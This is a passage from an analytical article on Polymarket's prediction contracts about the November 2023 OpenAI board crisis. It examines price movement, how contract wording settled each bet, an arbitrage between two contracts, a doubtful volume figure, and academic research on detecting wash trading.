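Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a rational forecaster who starts at 10% will have total movement above 1.64 at most 5% of the time, so a higher total in a single contract would be suspicious. The Altman price would have had to move between 10 and 55 cents about eight times to reach that limit. The limit is deliberately cautious. For a starting probability of 50%, their formula gives 2.69, while their numerical work suggests a true limit of about 1.31. Even if the limit for 10% were too high by the same factor, the Altman contract's movement would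 be well below the corrected limit.

Accounting for the missing weekend still doesn't show that the market overreacted. If Yes stood at a plausible 60 cents before Shear's appointment, the drop to 10 cents adds 0.25 to the total, bringing it to 0.56. That is above the 0.24 expected from a starting price of 60 cents, but well below the 5% limit of about 2.6.

The comparison also depends heavily on the starting price. Sunday night's 10 cents is the lowest price on record, so starting there makes the movement look as excessive as possible. Starting from 50 cents on Monday afternoon gives a total of 0.205, slightly below the expected 0.25. CoinDesk reported the 18-cent price because it was the day's low, and choosing highs and lows after the fact also tends to exaggerate the movement.

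Using every trade would not fix this. If the price moved back and forth by one cent between buy and sell offers at each of the 1,710 trades, these moves alone would add 0.17 to the sum of squared price changes, almost twice the total expected for a contract that starts at 10 cents.

A fair test needs many contracts. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test on data with a total movement below 3. Reaching that total would take about ten contracts on unrelated events, each as eventful as this one. When they applied the test to geopolitical forecasts by more than three thousand people, they found about 20% too much movement. After filtering out rapid changes that looked like trading noise, they found that sports prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved by about the right amount on average.

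## The smaller contracts on the OpenAI crisis

Polymarket listed at least ten contracts on the crisis, including the one on Altman's return. On the night of Sunday 19 November 2023, CoinDesk counted eight, with a total of just over $250,000 in them. The table covers the nine known contracts other than the one on Altman's return. Its volumes and trader counts come from Struct, which doesn't state how the contracts settled, so the last column gives the answer that best fits the terms, the events and the final prices.

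| Yes if… | Volume | Traders | Known prices for Yes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmett Shear is still chief executive through 26 November | $93,000 | 114 | 32¢ and 68¢ on Monday; 0.2–5¢ at the end | No |
| All four directors are gone by 26 November | $45,000 | 45 | None found | No |
| OpenAI or Altman announces his return to the board by 30 November | $15,000 | 47 | Mostly 0.1–2.4¢ at the end | No |
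| Ilya Sutskever is still full-time at OpenAI through 1 January | $44,000 | 78 | 89–99.9¢ at the end | Yes |
| Altman sues OpenAI by 31 December | $2 million (doubtful) | 34 | Mostly 0.1–4¢ at the end | No |
| Altman announces a new company by 24 November | $90,000 | 93 | 24¢ on Sunday; under 1¢ at the end | No |
| Altman faces a criminal charge by 30 November | Unknown | Unknown | 1¢ on Sunday | No |
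| Evidence links the firing to a data leak or privacy issue by 30 November | $68,000 | 29 | 0.1–2.3¢ at the end | No |
| Altman posts on Twitter by 19 November | $4,000 | 10 | 90–99¢ | Yes |

By Sunday, two of these contracts had little chance of resolving Yes. The chief operating officer's memo had denied malfeasance, which made a criminal charge unlikely. It had also ruled out "security/privacy practices" as a reason for the board's decision, so anyone buying Yes in the data-leak contract was betting that the memo was wrong.

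### What the wording decided

The Shear contract was the hardest to settle. It would resolve to Yes if he remained in the "official position of CEO" through Sunday 26 November, and to No if he stepped down, was replaced or otherwise ceased to hold the post. OpenAI announced its agreement in principle with Altman on Tuesday 21 November but did not formally reinstate him until Wednesday 29 November. Yes holders could therefore argue that Shear was still the official chief executive on Sunday, while No holders could answer that OpenAI had publicly chosen his replacement and that the terms accepted a consensus of media reports as evidence.

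Traders heavily favored No, which sold for between 95 and 99.8 cents in the last 25 entries on Struct. The contract almost certainly settled as No. One account bought 80 Yes shares at 5 cents each and later sold Yes shares at 0.2 cents each.

Polymarket may have clarified the terms of an OpenAI contract. In 2025 its traders argued over whether Andy Byron, the chief executive of the software company Astronomer, was "out" when his board put him on leave and appointed an interim replacement. According to Polymarket Guide's *The Fundamental Disagreement*, some traders judged this by the duties of a chief executive and others by the title. Polymarket then issued a clarification, and the price of Yes fell from 90 cents to 55. According to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification*, a trader called Domer complained that the company had handled "the OpenAI CEO market" differently. Domer could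 have meant the Shear contract, the Altman contract or another one.

The board contract was much easier to settle. Its terms, as listed by Struct, required Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley all to resign or be replaced for a Yes. D'Angelo kept his seat under the agreement, so the answer was No even though the other three left. The terms also required the departures to be official by 26 November, and the new board didn't formally take over until the 29th. No record of the settlement has surfaced.

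Polymarket's contract on Altman's board seat had the kind of clause that would have helped in the Shear contract. An announcement by 30 November that he would rejoin the board was enough for Yes, whenever he actually took the seat. However, the agreement left him off the board, and he didn't rejoin until March 2024. Struct lists the latest Yes trades at a tenth of a cent. Between trades at that price, one account paid 23 cents each for 75 Yes shares. With so few traders, that could be a mistaken offer that someone else quickly accepted.

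The new-company contract also accepted an announcement alone, but the announcement had to explicitly mention the creation of a company in which Altman would have a significant role. Yes stood at 24 cents on Sunday night. Microsoft announced soon afterwards that Altman would lead a new research group there, and its chief executive called him the group's CEO. This resembled the event in the contract, but a group inside Microsoft is not clearly a new company. Struct's last prices for Yes are below 1 cent, so traders evidently didn't expect the Microsoft job to count. More time would not have helped the Yes side, since Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* (2023), which also covered joining a competitor, ran until the end of 2024 and resolved to No.

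The Sutskever contract required him to stay in a "full-time position" at OpenAI. When Altman returned, he wrote that Sutskever was leaving the board and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at the company. Sutskever didn't announce his departure from OpenAI until May 2024. Someone could have questioned whether he was working full-time in December, but Yes reached 99.9 cents in Struct's final trades, so the market probably settled as Yes.

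### Shear at 68 cents and Altman at 55

Just before midnight in San Francisco on Monday, 20 November, CoinDesk reported a price of 68 cents for Shear staying through Sunday and 55 cents for Altman returning by the end of the year. The implied probabilities could add up to 123% because the contracts had different deadlines. If Shear lasted through Sunday and Altman replaced him in December, both would settle as Yes.

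The prices imply at least a 23% chance of such a late return. If Shear had a 68% chance of lasting through Sunday, Altman had at most a 32% chance of being back by then. His chance of returning by the end of the year was 55%, which leaves at least 23 points for a return after Sunday. That figure would be higher if someone other than Altman might replace Shear that week.

A trader who thought 23% was too high could have bought No in both contracts for about 77 cents, ignoring the gap between buying and selling prices. No on Shear cost about 32 cents and No on Altman about 45.

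| What happens | No on Shear pays | No on Altman pays | Pair pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman replaces Shear by Sunday | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Someone else replaces Shear by Sunday, and Altman returns later in the year | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Someone else replaces Shear by Sunday, and Altman doesn't return | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Shear lasts through Sunday, and Altman doesn't return | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Shear lasts through Sunday, and Altman returns later in the year | $0 | $0 | $0 |

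The pair loses everything only in the last case, so at 77 cents it is a bargain if that case has less than a 23% chance.

The 23% seems high, since most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave and the company could hardly wait until December to settle the matter. But the weekend's talks had already failed once. CoinDesk also pointed out that the Shear contract had much less money in it than the Altman contract, so traders may not have been able to buy or sell much at 68 cents.

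OpenAI announced the agreement within a day. If the Shear contract settled as No, the pair paid $1, a profit of 23 cents. But under the literal reading of "official position", Shear lasted through Sunday and Altman returned on the 29th. In that case, shown in the last row of the table, the trader would have lost all 77 cents despite being right that the crisis would end quickly.

### The lawsuit contract's $2 million

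Struct lists $2 million in volume for the contract on whether Altman would sue OpenAI, from 209 trades among 34 traders. That would be more than five times the $367,000 it lists for the contract on his return, and nearly 3% of the $73 million Polymarket handled that year. The average would be about $59,000 per trader.

The visible trades are far smaller than a $2 million total would suggest. The latest 25 entries total about $3,200, and 20 of them are under $10. The largest is a sale of No shares for $2,120. For the total to reach $2 million, the other 184 entries would have to average almost $11,000, compared with about $215 in the contract on Altman's return.

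CoinDesk reported on Sunday that all eight contracts together had only a little over $250,000 in them that night, so nearly all of the $2 million would have to have come later. By Tuesday night Altman had agreed to return, and a lawsuit against the company he was about to run again was far-fetched.

Struct's counting method may explain the figure. Struct shows all 13 entries for the Twitter contract, so its total can be checked. Their values add up to $4,093, which matches the listed $4,000. Counting each share once, at $1, would give about $3,100. Struct therefore seems to add the cash on both sides of each trade, which Slivkoff calls double-counting. It also seems to count the two sides as separate transactions, since the 13 entries come from only six matched orders. Struct probably counts the other contracts the same way, including the number of trades in the Altman contract. CoinDesk's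 running totals for that contract may use a different method, so they may not be comparable with Struct's total.

Double-counting can at most double a volume, so correcting for it would still leave about $1 million in the lawsuit contract. Counting shares instead of cash could inflate the volume far more, because $2,000 buys two million Yes shares at a tenth of a cent. But the Twitter figures don't fit a count of shares, and Struct has no obvious reason to treat one contract differently.

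A few very large purchases of No could also account for the $2 million. Buying No at 99 cents in late November would have earned about 1% by the end of December, or more than 9% a year, which might have appealed to someone with a lot of idle money. Traders did this on a smaller scale elsewhere. In the data-leak contract, Struct shows one account spending $3,980 on No at 98.6 cents for a possible profit of about $57. Two accounts could also have generated the lawsuit contract's missing volume by passing $11,000 worth of shares back and forth 92 times. Or the figure could be an error in Struct's data, since no other record of the contract's total has surfaced to check it against.

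### Research on artificial trading

Passing shares back and forth to inflate volume is called wash trading. The buyer and seller are the same person or are working together, so nobody's overall position changes. US law prohibits it. The most detailed study of wash trading on Polymarket is *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2026), by Sirolly, Ma and colleagues at Columbia University and Barnard College. It covers every order-book trade from 21 November 2022 to 12 October 2025, a total of 67.7 million trades worth $15.5 billion among 1.33 million accounts.

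Their method looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly open and close positions and trade mostly with each other. It first gives each account a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the account's volume in contracts where it closed a position at least once, meaning it sold at least 99.5% of its largest holding. It then repeatedly replaces each score with the average of the account's original score and the current volume-weighted average score of the accounts it traded with, until the scores stop changing.

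Two accounts that always close their positions and trade only with each other both start with a score of 1 and stay there. A legitimate market maker, which earns money by buying and selling all day, may also start at 1. But if its customers all hold their shares until settlement, they start at 0. If they trade only with the market maker, its score converges to two-thirds and theirs to one-third. The researchers flag a trade only if both accounts score above a threshold, which they set between 0.8 and 0.99 for each contract, so they would not flag these trades.

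The researchers classified nearly 25% of all volume as likely wash trading. The share peaked at almost 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% that October. It was much higher in sports contracts (45% over the whole period) than in election contracts (17%). One reason for wash trading was the hope that Polymarket would issue its own token and reward past users according to their activity. When the study first appeared, Fortune (2025) noted that the researchers did not suggest Polymarket itself was responsible.

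One of their examples shows how little money a wash trader needs. In a November 2024 contract on the presidential vote in Pennsylvania, two accounts traded the same 7,291 No shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. The shares were worth about $7,200, but the trades added roughly $645,000 to the contract's volume. A similar pattern would produce most of the lawsuit contract's listed volume, though nothing in the visible trades suggests one.

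The study's data include 2023, but the 25% figure should not be applied to that year. Suspicious trading began to trend upward only in July 2024, and the $73 million of trading in 2023 is about half a percent of the total studied. Volume relative to the value of outstanding shares was also lower in 2023 than in the next two years, which fits with less artificial trading. Since 27 April 2023 Polymarket has blocked accounts from trading with themselves, so a wash trader needed at least two accounts by the time of the OpenAI crisis.

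The estimates are uncertain because nobody has a confirmed list of wash trades to check them against. The method can also miss some cases. With the researchers' preferred settings, it did not flag an account that sold about 12,000 shares and bought them back 280 times within several hours, each time with three new partners.

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) used a narrower test, which catches only accounts that trade with themselves or immediately reverse a trade with the same partner. Across 600 contracts and 6.4 million trades, the median share of suspicious trading was 0.97%, and the highest in any contract was 22.2%. Its author, Dubach, collected the data between February and April 2026, so the results don't directly measure trading in 2023.

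Both tests would be hard to interpret in contracts as small as those on the OpenAI crisis. Two accounts appear in the latest trades of six of the nine contracts, and in three of them they traded directly with each other. A few regulars trading in every OpenAI contract would often have had nobody else to trade with, so this pattern is less suspicious here than it might be on a busy exchange.
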